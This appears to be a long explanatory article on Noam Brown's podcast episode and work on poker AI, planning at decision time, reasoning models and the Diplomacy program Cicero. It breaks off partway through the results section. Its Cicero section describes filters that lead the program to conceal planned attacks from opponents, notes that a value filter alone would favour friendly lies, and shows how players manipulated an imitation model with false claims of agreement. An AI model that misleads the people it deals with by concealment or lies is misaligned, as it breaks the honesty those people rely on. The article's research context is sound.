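# Noam Brown on the Lex Fridman Podcast (#344, December 2022): Poker AI, Cicero, Honesty and Planning

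## The episode, its guest and the games it discusses

On 6 December 2022 the podcaster and computer scientist Lex Fridman published episode 344 of his podcast, "AI vs Humans in Poker and Games of Strategic Negotiation", a conversation of about two and a half hours with Noam Brown. Brown builds game-playing programs and was then a research scientist at FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Meta, Facebook's parent company. He had led the research on Cicero, which Meta had announced two weeks earlier. Cicero plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with people in plain English. Brown had earlier co-created Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to beat top professionals at two-player and six-player no-limit poker respectively.

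According to the chapter times on the official page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown*, the conversation covers poker from the sixth minute to 1:17, with digressions on chess and on who the greatest poker player of all time might be. It then covers Diplomacy until 2:09, mostly in a 42-minute chapter on AI negotiating with humans, the longest in the episode. The remaining twenty-odd minutes briefly cover AI in geopolitics, human-like AI for games, ethics (about four minutes), artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across intellectual work in general) and advice to beginners.

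Brown argued that search, the computation a program does when it makes a decision, matters as much as its earlier training. He also held that a program cannot cooperate with people unless it models how they really behave, and that lying usually hurts a negotiator more than it helps, because it erodes trust. All these points appear in Summify's *Noam Brown*, a machine-generated summary of the episode that isn't in Brown's own words.

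### Brown's career

Brown came to AI through poker. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, and Libratus came out of that work. In the abstract of *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk he gave as a student, Brown already argued, as he did to Fridman years later, that games with hidden cards are fundamentally harder for a computer than games like chess, and that planning in real time is a large part of the solution.

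In a guest lecture for the Stanford University course *CS25*, Brown explained why he and his colleagues turned to Diplomacy in 2019, after Pluribus. By then, machines had overtaken strong human players at Arimaa (a chess-like game designed to be hard for computers), Go, poker and the video game StarCraft, all within about four years. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had also shown that year that language processing was advancing faster than they expected. They wanted a problem that nobody could solve just by scaling up existing methods, and they chose Diplomacy as "the hardest game to make an AI for".

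He left Meta within a year of the Fridman episode. He was still at the laboratory in February 2023, when the AI company Imbue released an interview with him on its podcast (Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, 2023). By 19 October he was at OpenAI, investigating multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models, according to the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford that day (Brown's *CICERO*, 2023). He became one of the early contributors to o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and introduced him as an OpenAI researcher now working on multi-agent systems, in which many AI agents tackle a task together (Patel's *Noam Brown*, 2026). He was still at the company in late November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*.

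Brown also became very good at Diplomacy. In a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he explained that he had to learn the game in order to debug Cicero. When the program made a move that no human would make, somebody had to judge whether it was a bug or a brilliant idea. He entered tournaments and watched tutorial videos, and he kept playing after the project ended. He came third in a major online championship in 2024 and won the World Diplomacy Championship in San Francisco in 2025. He told Latent Space that he hadn't used Cicero at the tournament, though he thought that watching it play had inspired and helped him. Winning the championship gives his opinions about negotiation somewhat more weight than they had in December 2022, although one player's success is weak evidence for a general rule.

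### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and self-play

The poker half of the conversation draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its simplest case is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. Chess, Go and heads-up (two-player) poker are examples. The players have no common interest, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

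Poker, unlike chess and Go, is a game of imperfect information, which means players cannot see everything that matters, above all the opponent's cards. In Texas hold 'em, each player holds two hidden cards out of 52, which makes 1,326 possible hands. Brown told Latent Space that this was a fairly limited number and contrasted it with Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of 40 pieces and the number of possible arrangements approaches 40 factorial (40 × 39 × 38 × ... × 1).

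Because poker players can't see each other's cards, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, whereas the best move in chess depends only on the position. An opponent who has never seen the player bluff will fold, and one who sees a bluff every hand will call. A poker strategy therefore has to give the probability of each action, such as betting or folding, for each hand and situation.

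How should a player choose the probabilities? The standard answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Rock, paper, scissors is small enough to check by hand. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose that one player throws each shape a third of the time at random. Whatever the opponent throws, the average result is

(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = 0.

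If both play this way, neither can do better by switching, so this is the equilibrium. If a player favors any shape over the others, an opponent can exploit it. For example, against a player who throws rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round.

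Against someone who always throws rock, the equilibrium player still averages zero, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round. Brown made the same point about poker in 2025. An equilibrium strategy will not lose to anyone on average if the seats are fair (in poker, if the players take turns acting first), but it takes less money from a weak player than a strategy built to exploit that player's mistakes. Developers of game programs have mostly chosen the safer equilibrium approach. Failing to exploit mistakes matters less in poker than in rock, paper, scissors, because a weak poker player makes many bets that lose money even against an opponent who is not trying to exploit those mistakes.

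Programs find such strategies without human examples through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves and shift towards whatever would have done better. If two copies begin by throwing too much rock, paper starts to win more often, then scissors, then rock again. With a suitable learning rule, the swings cancel out and the average over many rounds settles at a third for each move. In the *Stanford CS25* lecture, Brown said that self-play in two-player zero-sum games is guaranteed to arrive at an unbeatable strategy, starting completely from scratch. This guarantee is a proven theorem, and the poker programs relied on it, but it applies to learning rules designed for the purpose, and often to the average of the play rather than its latest version.

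It does not carry over to games in which the players also have interests in common. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, and a driver who had practised only against copies of itself might have learned the wrong one for the country. In the lecture, Brown's own example was that a program that learned Diplomacy purely by self-play would have no reason to use English. It would invent some "weird, gibberish robot language" and be unable to cooperate with the six humans at its table.

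### Diplomacy

Diplomacy dates from the 1950s, and Brown described it to the Stanford students as the favourite game of John F. Kennedy and Henry Kissinger. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: England, France, Germany, Austria, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The aim is to control a majority of the map, which in the standard rules means 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each centre is a province that supports one army or fleet. Outright victory is rare, and most games end with several powers surviving. In the version Brown described, each player then scores according to their share of the map.

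Each turn begins with five to fifteen minutes, depending on the version, in which players talk privately in pairs about this turn's moves and longer plans for dividing up a neighbour. Then everyone writes down orders in secret, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. Meta AI states in its public guide to the game that "There are no binding agreements", so a player may promise anything and write down something else, and the other side finds out only when it is too late to respond. Players can see all the pieces throughout, but they cannot see what the others have said to one another or what they are about to order.

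Promises matter because of how combat works. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. In Brown's example, set on the border of Austria and Russia, an army in Budapest and an army in Warsaw both try to move into Galicia, the province between them. It is one against one, so they bounce, meaning both stay where they were and Galicia remains empty. If a second army, in Vienna, gives up its own move to support the attack from Budapest, it is two against one, and the army from Budapest moves in.

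The supporting unit does not have to belong to the same player, as Brown went on to say, and this one rule turns a war game into a game of negotiation. Take the army in Vienna away and put a Turkish one in Romania, which also borders Galicia. Austria and Russia are still deadlocked, and the outcome rests with a third party who has no unit in the contest:

| Order to the Turkish army | Strength of the attack from Budapest | Strength of the attack from Warsaw | Who enters Galicia |
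|---|---|---|---|
| Support Budapest | 2 | 1 | Austria |
| Support Warsaw | 1 | 2 | Russia |
| Stay put | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Both neighbours will court the Turkish player, who can privately promise support to each and will disappoint at least one. The Austrian player needs the promise but cannot check it. Asking for help also reveals a player's plans, because a support order has to name the exact move it supports. If the Austrian player asks for support into Galicia, the Turkish player learns that the army in Budapest is about to leave.

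Turkey can exploit this knowledge. If it has another army in Serbia, next to Budapest, it can support the Austrian army into Galicia as agreed and move into Budapest on the same turn. Galicia is not a supply centre but Budapest is, so Austria has gained a province but can sustain one fewer unit. Players call this kind of betrayal a stab. Here Turkey has kept its promise and may have said nothing false, only failed to mention the order to the army in Serbia. A simpler stab is to promise support and never write the order.

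Units can also support each other in defence, as in a conversation Brown showed at Stanford between Russia and Austria, which Cicero was playing. England had just moved a fleet from Norway into Russia's St Petersburg, and Russia told Austria that the end might be near. Austria commiserated, suggested a deal with Germany, and then turned to the south, where Turkish forces were next to the Russian port of Sevastopol. It asked whether Russia could use its units in Ukraine and Romania to help Sevastopol hold, and offered to support Romania in turn. Russia replied that it was already supporting Sevastopol.

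That offer was more useful to Russia than sympathy. Most powers start the game with three units (Russia has four) and face six rivals, so a player without an ally mostly bounces. A reliable ally adds strength turn after turn. A stab usually helps only once, and afterward the victim has good reason to warn the other players and spend the rest of the game on revenge. Stabbing an ally is most tempting when the gain is large, or when so few turns remain that revenge hardly matters.

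Brown acknowledged that the game has a reputation for ruining friendships, because an alliance may last three or four hours before one partner wrecks the other's position. He told the Stanford class that expert players instead see it as a game about "building trust in an environment that encourages you to not trust anyone".

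## Brown's case for planning at the moment of decision

Brown spent the first three or four years of his doctorate on poker programs that did nearly all their computing in advance. As he recalled in Stanford CS25's *Strategic Games*, such a program might train for two months on thousands of processors and then play almost instantly, reading its moves from a stored table. The professionals it faced would stop to think about a difficult hand, sometimes for five seconds and sometimes for five minutes. Brown came to believe that his programs lacked this pause, though adding it was harder in poker than in chess.

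### Why hidden cards complicate planning

A poker program can't plan from its own two cards alone, because a bluff's value depends on how often the player bluffs. A sensible opponent considers every hand the player would have bet with, including those the player doesn't hold.

Suppose the pot holds $100 in the last round of betting and one player bets another $100. The opponent has a middling hand that beats a bluff and loses to anything else. Calling wins $200 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses $100 otherwise. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling earns on average

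(1/3 × 200) − (2/3 × 100) = 0,

which is the same as folding. If the bettor bluffs less than this, the opponent should always fold, and if the bettor bluffs more, the opponent should always call. In general, the share of bluffs that leaves the opponent indifferent is bet / (pot + 2 × bet). The opponent has a balance to keep as well, and must call pot / (pot + bet) of the time, so that bluffing earns nothing extra.

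| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of the time the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Ten times the pot | 48% | 9% |

The last row explains a habit of Libratus that surprised its opponents. According to the machine-generated summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Libratus sometimes bet ten times the pot, which people rarely did, and elite players have since copied it. With a bet that large, a player with eleven strong hands can add ten bluffs, compared with five or six for a pot-sized bet. When bluffs and strong hands are in this balance, each bet wins the value of the pot on average, so the player gains by bluffing with more hands. This works only if the strong hands are almost certain to be best, because an opponent with a better hand wins an enormous bet.

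To plan one bet, a poker program has to plan for every hand it might hold at that point. Otherwise it cannot check whether it is bluffing too often or too rarely.

### Learning from regret

Libratus and Pluribus learned their basic strategies through counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play. The program starts by playing at random against a copy of itself. After a hand, it reviews each decision and calculates what the actions it did not take, the counterfactuals, would have earned. It can do this because it controls both sides.

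Say that it called a bet and won $50, and that raising would have won $150. The regret for not raising is 150 − 50 = 100, and the program adds this to a running total for raising in that situation. Suppose that after some more hands the totals stand at 100 for raising, 50 for calling and less than zero for folding. The program now chooses in proportion to the positive totals: it raises 100/150 or 2/3 of the time, calls 1/3 of the time and never folds. Its copy adapts to the new habit, which changes the regrets, and the cycle repeats over millions of hands. (The full algorithm compares each action with the average result of the current mix, and gives more weight to situations that the deal and the opponent's play make likely.)

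This is one of the learning rules that the self-play guarantee covers, but the game is still too big to work through. According to the summary of the podcast, no-limit poker has about 10^161 decision points. Developers therefore sorted similar situations into "buckets" and computed one strategy for each bucket. More buckets meant a finer strategy, and Brown's early research was largely about finding ways to handle more of them. He increased the number about a hundredfold.

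### What search added

In 2015 Claudico, a program from Brown and Sandholm's group, lost to four professionals by nine big blinds per hundred hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) Brown then measured the effect of letting a program stop and compute during play.

The stored strategy became a starting point for the program to refine during play. At a difficult decision, a program with search uses the betting so far to estimate how likely each player is to hold each possible hand. It then recalculates its strategy for the rest of the game in finer detail, covering every hand it might hold, and takes the action the new strategy prescribes for its real cards. Theoretical guarantees matter here because reworking one part of a strategy in isolation can make the whole easier to exploit, and Brown described Libratus's planning methods as having such guarantees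 in the abstract of his student talk.

Brown measured a program's distance from equilibrium, or how much it would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. He told the Stanford CS25 audience that using a hundred times as many buckets cut this distance roughly in half, while adding search cut it by a factor of seven. By extending the trend for programs without search, he estimated that a program would need to be about 100,000 times larger to get the same benefit. He said all his earlier work would be "a footnote" compared with search.

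His estimate is roughly consistent with those figures. A sevenfold reduction is about 2.8 halvings, and a hundredfold growth for each halving gives about 400,000. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the programs he built, and it compares only the sizes of strategies, leaving out the computation that search requires at every decision.

Brown gave several reasons why other poker researchers had not concentrated on search, though some had tried it. The field had grown out of game theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), not chess and Go. Search made experiments slow and expensive. The annual computer poker competition, which many teams were trying to win, limited how much computing power programs could use during play. Most importantly, researchers expected only perhaps a tenfold improvement from search, so they put their effort elsewhere.

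### Libratus and Pluribus

Brown spent the next year scaling up search, and in January 2017 Libratus played four top professionals for $200,000 in prize money. It won by 15 big blinds per hundred hands over 120,000 hands, or 18,000 big blinds in total. Each big blind was $100 in play money, so the winnings were $1.8 million, close to the "nearly two million dollars" in the podcast summary. Each professional lost. Brown put the result at four standard deviations, which luck alone would produce about once in 30,000 matches.

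The team did not design Libratus to read its opponents. Brown told Imbue in 2023 that people are very good at finding weaknesses, so the team wanted a strategy that would hold up even if the opponents knew it. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes one way the program did respond to them, which was to move closer to equilibrium where they had been looking for holes. Search was therefore not the only change between the defeat in 2015 and the victory in 2017, so the difference in results does not isolate its effect. Brown's comparison of programs with and without search is better evidence of that effect, and the match shows that the complete system could beat very good players.

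Libratus always searched to the end of the hand. That takes far too much computation with six players, so Pluribus, which beat professionals in 2019, looked only a few moves ahead and estimated the value of what came after. Chess programs had long done this, but the method can fail when information is hidden, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a program plans only its own throw and scores each option by its expected result in equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors all score zero, so always throwing rock looks as good as mixing the three, although any opponent who noticed would win every round. Pluribus avoided this by assuming that each player could choose among several ways of playing on from the point where the search stopped, so its search accounted for replies that would exploit a lopsided strategy.

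Pluribus cost less than $150 to train at cloud prices and ran on 28 processor cores with no graphics chips. According to the podcast summary, Libratus cost $100,000, more than 600 times as much, though it played a smaller game. Brown concluded in the Stanford lecture that the advance came from the algorithm and "would have been doable 20 years ago" if anyone had known how.

### The comparison with Go

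Brown also pointed to Go, since poker might have been a special case. The Elo scale rates players by their results, and a player with a 120-point lead wins about two games in three. He put the threshold for superhuman Go at around 3,600. AlphaGo Zero, the strongest version of DeepMind's Go program, rated around 5,200 with search, but its neural network rated only about 3,000 without search during play, well below the best humans. Brown said in the lecture that nobody had yet built a network that could beat top humans at Go without some form of search.

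He then applied a rule of thumb that 120 Elo points cost either a doubling of the model and its training or a doubling of the search during play. He rounded the gap to 2,000 points and again arrived at a factor of about 100,000:

2,000 / 120 ≈ 16.7 doublings, and 2^16.7 ≈ 100,000.

With the full gap of 2,200 points, the factor is about 330,000. This estimate is sensitive to the rule of thumb. At 150 points per doubling, the factor would be about 26,000, which is still very large.

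Under this rule, doubling the search helps no more than doubling the training. But developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, while they pay for search each time. Search is therefore the better choice when there are few decisions and each is worth a lot. Brown's examples at Stanford were a new life-saving drug and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He thought people would be willing to use a great deal of computation to get an answer to either.

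### Objections from size, theory and generality

Brown accepted that a large enough network would eventually match one with search, and objected only to the scale required. There is also evidence that networks can absorb a lot of planning. Eric Jang, who comes from robotics, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had long found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could replace such a deep search of possible games. But AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games in which search had chosen the moves. If the developers had removed search from training too, Brown said, the program "wouldn't even get off the ground". The network's choices therefore partly reflect planning done during training, which makes the choice between bigger networks and more search less stark than Brown's factor of 100,000 suggests.

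In six-player poker, the chips still add up to zero, but two players can both do badly to the benefit of a third, and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Pluribus won anyway, by a statistically significant margin. According to the podcast summary, it won because poker is adversarial and leaves players little room to cooperate. That explanation is plausible, but the result is encouraging evidence rather than proof that the method works with many players, and it is a poor guide to games that reward alliances.

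A more serious difficulty for a general theory of AI was that each success had used a different kind of search. Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and tracks how they turn out, while poker programs recalculated an equilibrium. Brown's descriptions of how widely his methods applied changed over time. As a student he called the Libratus algorithms "domain-independent", and Sandholm listed possible uses from electricity markets to planning medical treatment. In Fortune (2019), Brown suggested applying the work on Pluribus to business negotiation and cybersecurity, and said it could apply to "countless scenarios". By February 2023 he was telling Imbue that search in poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific".

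Both descriptions are defensible. The algorithms contain no poker knowledge and can run on the rules of another game with hidden information. But they must track every hidden possibility, which quickly becomes impractical. Omaha, a poker variant with four hidden cards, has 270,725 possible starting hands, about 200 times as many as Texas hold 'em. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that developers could use shortcuts for Omaha, but that the poker methods break down altogether in Stratego. An open-ended conversation has no predefined list of possibilities to track.

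At Stanford, Brown used "search" more broadly, to mean any way of improving an answer by using more computation. He admitted that nobody yet had a general method for this. The closest was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, but he hoped for something better.

### Data and general intelligence

Brown thought AI lacked data efficiency as well as search. Towards the end of the podcast, according to the episode summary, he called poor data efficiency a major obstacle to artificial general intelligence. A program may need millions of games to learn what a person picks up in far fewer. He suggested that programs might start with broad knowledge of the world, as people do when they learn an unfamiliar game, instead of learning each task from scratch.

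Brown returned to this in 2026, in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. He said that from about 2017 to 2021, the main goal in reinforcement learning was to do without human data. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had succeeded with only the rules and a lot of computation, but attempts to repeat this in StarCraft went badly. Training on internet text then worked so well that he now thinks learning from scratch, though possible in theory, is the wrong path for the foreseeable future. This supports his suggestion about background knowledge, but it is a weaker answer on data efficiency, because a language model acquires that knowledge from far more text than anyone could read.

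Brown's forecasts about general intelligence have been less reliable than his views on search. In 2017 he told Reddit users he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years, and said he would be very afraid if one did. With about a year and a half left, he told his interviewer that the prediction was "not looking great". He thought existing models could probably produce such a novel with enough scaffolding, meaning software that divides the work and coordinates many calls to a model. He wanted to see it done with very little scaffolding before calling the result general intelligence.

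### Reasoning models

The general method came sooner than Brown had expected. He told Latent Space about a conversation with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which they agreed that language models needed something beyond more training. Sutskever thought it might not be so hard to find. Brown, who believed it would take a long time, now says he was wrong. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, less than two years after the podcast. There had been plenty of doubt inside the company, where many researchers were interested in reasoning mainly as a way around a shortage of training data, rather than as a way to use more computation on each answer.

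A reasoning model produces a long run of text in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and developers train it to do this well. Unlike Libratus, it doesn't search a tree of possible moves or calculate an equilibrium. Brown's broad claim that extra computation at the moment of use can help as much as a huge increase in size carried over from poker, but the algorithms did not. One of the Latent Space hosts noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found Monte Carlo tree search of little use for its language models.

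Brown added that a model must already be fairly capable before thinking longer helps it, a condition that was easy to overlook in the poker results. He doubted that reasoning would have helped GPT-2 much, and compared it to a pigeon that could think about chess for a thousand years without improving. Thinking longer also helps little with recall. A model that doesn't know someone's date of birth and can't look it up may narrow down the period but won't deduce the date.

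He was more optimistic in response to the common objection that reasoning models improve only where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. His counterexample was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes long reports. No simple test can identify the best possible report, but people can tell a good one from a mediocre one, and he thought this was enough to make progress. The popularity of one product is fairly weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

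Longer thinking also has practical limits. Brown expected models to go from thinking for three minutes to three hours, three days and eventually three weeks. Each step costs more, although models are also getting more out of the same computation. Time may be a harder limit to overcome than computation. If a model takes three weeks to answer, researchers must wait at least that long to see whether a change has helped, and they can run only some of their experiments in parallel. He called this the strongest case for expecting AI progress to take a long time.

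Brown also did not expect language models to repeat the whole history of Go AI. AlphaGo began with human games and added search during play, and later versions became far stronger through self-play. Language models have been through the equivalents of the first two stages, but Brown warned that the same kind of self-play would lead to very odd behaviour in mathematics, which is not a two-player zero-sum game.

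In 2026 he still thought the field underestimated computation at the moment of use. He told The Transcript Desk that giving a model a single test score made little sense, because the score depends on how much computation the tester allows. He preferred to plot results against cost. This matters for safety testing as well as for rankings, because a developer may judge a model safe with $10 of computation per question, while a user who strings many queries together can spend $1,000.

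In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, Brown's example of an answer worth paying for, with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

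The passages of Alpöge's announcement in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe the mathematics and how far Claude "outpaced" him near the end, but not how much computation the work took. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a smaller result along the way. Better models, expert guidance and longer computation may all have contributed to the later success, but without a breakdown nobody can say how much of it was due to search.

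## Brown's case for honest negotiation, and how Cicero was built

Libratus and Pluribus had learned poker without studying any human games, and Brown and his colleagues tried the same approach on Diplomacy. They left out the conversation, so players only wrote orders, and trained a program called DORA purely by self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player version, it did no better than average against six programs that had learned from human games. But when one of those programs played against six copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin, so a program's results depended on which other programs were in the game.

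According to the summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Brown said that a program trained on the two-player game did disastrously when it played with six humans. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues confirm in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced Cicero, that the self-play program played poorly with people even when nobody could talk. In the No Priors podcast episode *Noam Brown, Co-creator of CICERO, Research Scientist at FAIR/META*, Brown explained that a program that has only played itself may support an ally into one province without discussing it, treating the move as obvious, while a human ally thinks it equally obvious to go somewhere else. The humans then find the program useless as a partner and work with each other.

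The opposite approach is to copy people. Brown told No Priors that most of the available games came from fairly weak players, and that even in chess and Go, programs trained only to imitate human games fell short of expert play. In Diplomacy, imitation also made a program easy to manipulate. In his Stanford CS25 lecture, Brown described a player who wants support for a move into Paris and writes "Thanks for agreeing to support me" when the program has agreed to nothing. In the training games, people wrote this after the other player had agreed, so the program infers that it should give the support, even if that is a terrible move.

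### Learning from human conversations

Cicero's training data came from webDiplomacy.net, where people had been playing casually for almost twenty years. The site supplied 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversation, for a total of about 12.9 million messages. Brown said on No Priors that the project could not have happened without the deal with the site. Another popular site had periodically deleted its records, and others refused to share theirs. The team started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that had already been trained on internet text, then trained it further on the Diplomacy messages.

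The researchers wanted the model to turn a plan into a message, so every message in the training data needed a label giving the plan behind it. They called this plan an intent and defined it as the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. Using the moves that the two players went on to make as labels would pair some friendly promises with attacks, as when Austria promises to support Russia and then attacks. After enough such examples, the model would learn to write friendly promises whenever Cicero planned to attack.

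*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team dealt with this. For each turn, they estimated how likely a player was to begin the next one with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5% of turns where this was most likely and trained a separate model on the rest to predict moves from conversation. This model then labelled the messages. To make it label what a message proposed rather than what happened later, the team hid the rest of the conversation and inserted invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders. A promise of support should then get the label "support", even if the player later broke it.

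On a small test set the researchers labelled by hand, the method matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method. But the 5% cutoff was a design choice, not a measurement of how often people lie, so some lies probably remained.

### From the board to a message

Cicero predicts what every player will do before it writes a message. It starts with a model that imitates human play, using the board, recent moves and Cicero's own conversations. In an example based on a real game, Cicero is playing France and has offered England a truce. England agrees to withdraw if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, which would leave France open to attack. Brown said at Stanford that the imitation model alone might make these moves just because England had suggested them.

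Cicero corrects such predictions with a planning method called piKL (pronounced "pickle"). Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it in a project that Brown initiated. piKL looks for moves with high expected value but subtracts a penalty for departing from the way people play. The penalty is a number λ (lambda) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single decision, with everyone else's moves held fixed, the best compromise is

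probability of a move ∝ human probability × exp(value / λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose the imitation model gives an 80% chance to accepting England's terms, which is worth 0, and a 20% chance to keeping the armies in place, which is worth 1. With λ = 1, accepting has a weight of 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 and staying has a weight of 0.2 × exp(1) ≈ 0.54. The probability of staying is therefore 0.54 / (0.8 + 0.54), or about 40%. Other values of λ give very different results:

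| λ | Weight of accepting | Weight of staying | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 29.7 | 97% |

A very large λ reproduces the human probabilities, and as λ approaches zero only the value matters. Cicero measures value as a share of the final score, which averages one seventh per player, so it needs a much smaller λ than those in the table. It draws from six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, and scales them to the situation. The range allows for players who do roughly what the conversation suggests and for players who take the best move.

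In a real turn, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, so Cicero repeats the calculation, adjusting each prediction to fit the others. Because conversations are private, it does this separately for each pair made up of itself and one rival, 256 times per pair. If Cicero is playing Italy and has discussed a move with Austria, it must not predict that France will react to a plan France doesn't know about.

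Cicero has no lie detector for the messages it receives. It takes a promise as evidence of what a player will do, but gives the promise less weight if breaking it would benefit that player. In the truce example, it pulled its fleet back but kept its armies on the coast.

There is good evidence that piKL captures something about people as well as making the program stronger. Brown and colleagues report that, with suitable values of λ, it predicts strong human players better than imitation alone in chess, Go, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. Brown and Fridman spent about six minutes on what such human-like programs could do for games. According to the episode summary, they discussed practice partners that imitate a particular player, such as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and video game characters that are more engaging to talk to. They also discussed the drawback that cheating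 in online games is harder to detect when a program plays like a person.

The values come from another network, trained by self-play while piKL kept the play close to human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) had already combined self-play and piKL in this way for Diplomacy without conversation. Simulating conversations during self-play would have required an enormous amount of computation, so the input to Cicero's value network includes the board and recent moves but none of the messages.

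Cicero then chooses its own move. It takes the one with the highest expected value against its predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fit what it has said. The preference is small. With the λ of 0.003 that Cicero uses here, a move that the imitation model considers ten times less likely needs only

0.003 × ln(10) ≈ 0.007

more expected score to win out, or less than one percentage point. Conversation therefore influences what Cicero expects of others much more than it restricts what Cicero does.

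This move becomes half of the intent. The other half is a move for the player Cicero is about to write to. Cicero picks the move that would help Cicero most from those the player might plausibly make. It gives both halves to the language model as text, along with the board and the conversation so far. When Cicero was playing England, the model asked France for support if the plan was to take Belgium, and offered France support if the plan was to help France take it.

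Giving the model a plan improved its messages. Two expert players from the research team rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan when the model had been given it, compared with 76% when the model had only the conversation. The share they considered notably better than an average person's message rose from 21% to 37%. Brown said this was because the language model no longer had to work out a strategy and could focus on dialogue.

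These ratings came before any filtering, and the model still made many mistakes. Sixteen classifiers checked its messages for nonsense, such as a wrong province or a miscounted army, and rejected 53% of them in tournament games. Other filters removed insults, repetition and references to things Cicero couldn't know about, such as previous games. Once a message passed, Cicero sent it and started the process again, as it did whenever a message arrived. At the end of the turn it played its latest plan, so a message that was true when Cicero sent it could be false by the time the orders were due.

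### Keeping an attack secret

Conditioning messages on real plans caused a problem when the plan was to attack the recipient. Brown called the dialogue model "kind of dumb" about this. In early testing, Cicero, playing England, told France of its hostile intentions and added, "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant."

The team's solution was value-based filtering. For each candidate message, Cicero predicts how the recipient would act after reading it, and then calculates the expected value of its own planned move against that response. With made-up numbers, suppose an attack on France is worth 0.20 if France leaves its border open and 0.10 if France defends. After a bland message France defends 20% of the time, and after the threat it defends 90% of the time. The plan is then worth

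- after the bland message, 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18
- after the threat, 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.11

and the threat scores much worse. Cicero generates eight candidates and uses the filter only when the gap between the best and the worst is large enough, which the team set to happen about 15% of the time. It then discards the bottom three and picks at random from the others. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the kept message over the discarded one 62% of the time. That is a real improvement but a modest one, and it fits the team's aim of preventing the worst blunders.

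Value-based filtering does not check whether a message is true. A friendly lie would leave France even less prepared than a bland message, so on its own the filter would favor the lie. Two other parts of Cicero work against lying. The dialogue model works from the true plan, and a separate filter removes messages that make the planned moves seem less likely. Of the 1,013 messages the team used to calibrate this second filter, 20 contradicted the plan, and the filter caught only 13 of them (65%).

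When Cicero plans an attack, one filter discourages it from admitting the plan and another from denying it, so it usually makes small talk or says nothing. Brown wanted this. He told the Stanford class that the program should send something bland or nothing at all, and "not an outright lie necessarily". Withholding a plan this way can mislead an opponent badly, but it isn't a lie in the sense of stating something the speaker believes is false.

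### Results against human players

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held at the end, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

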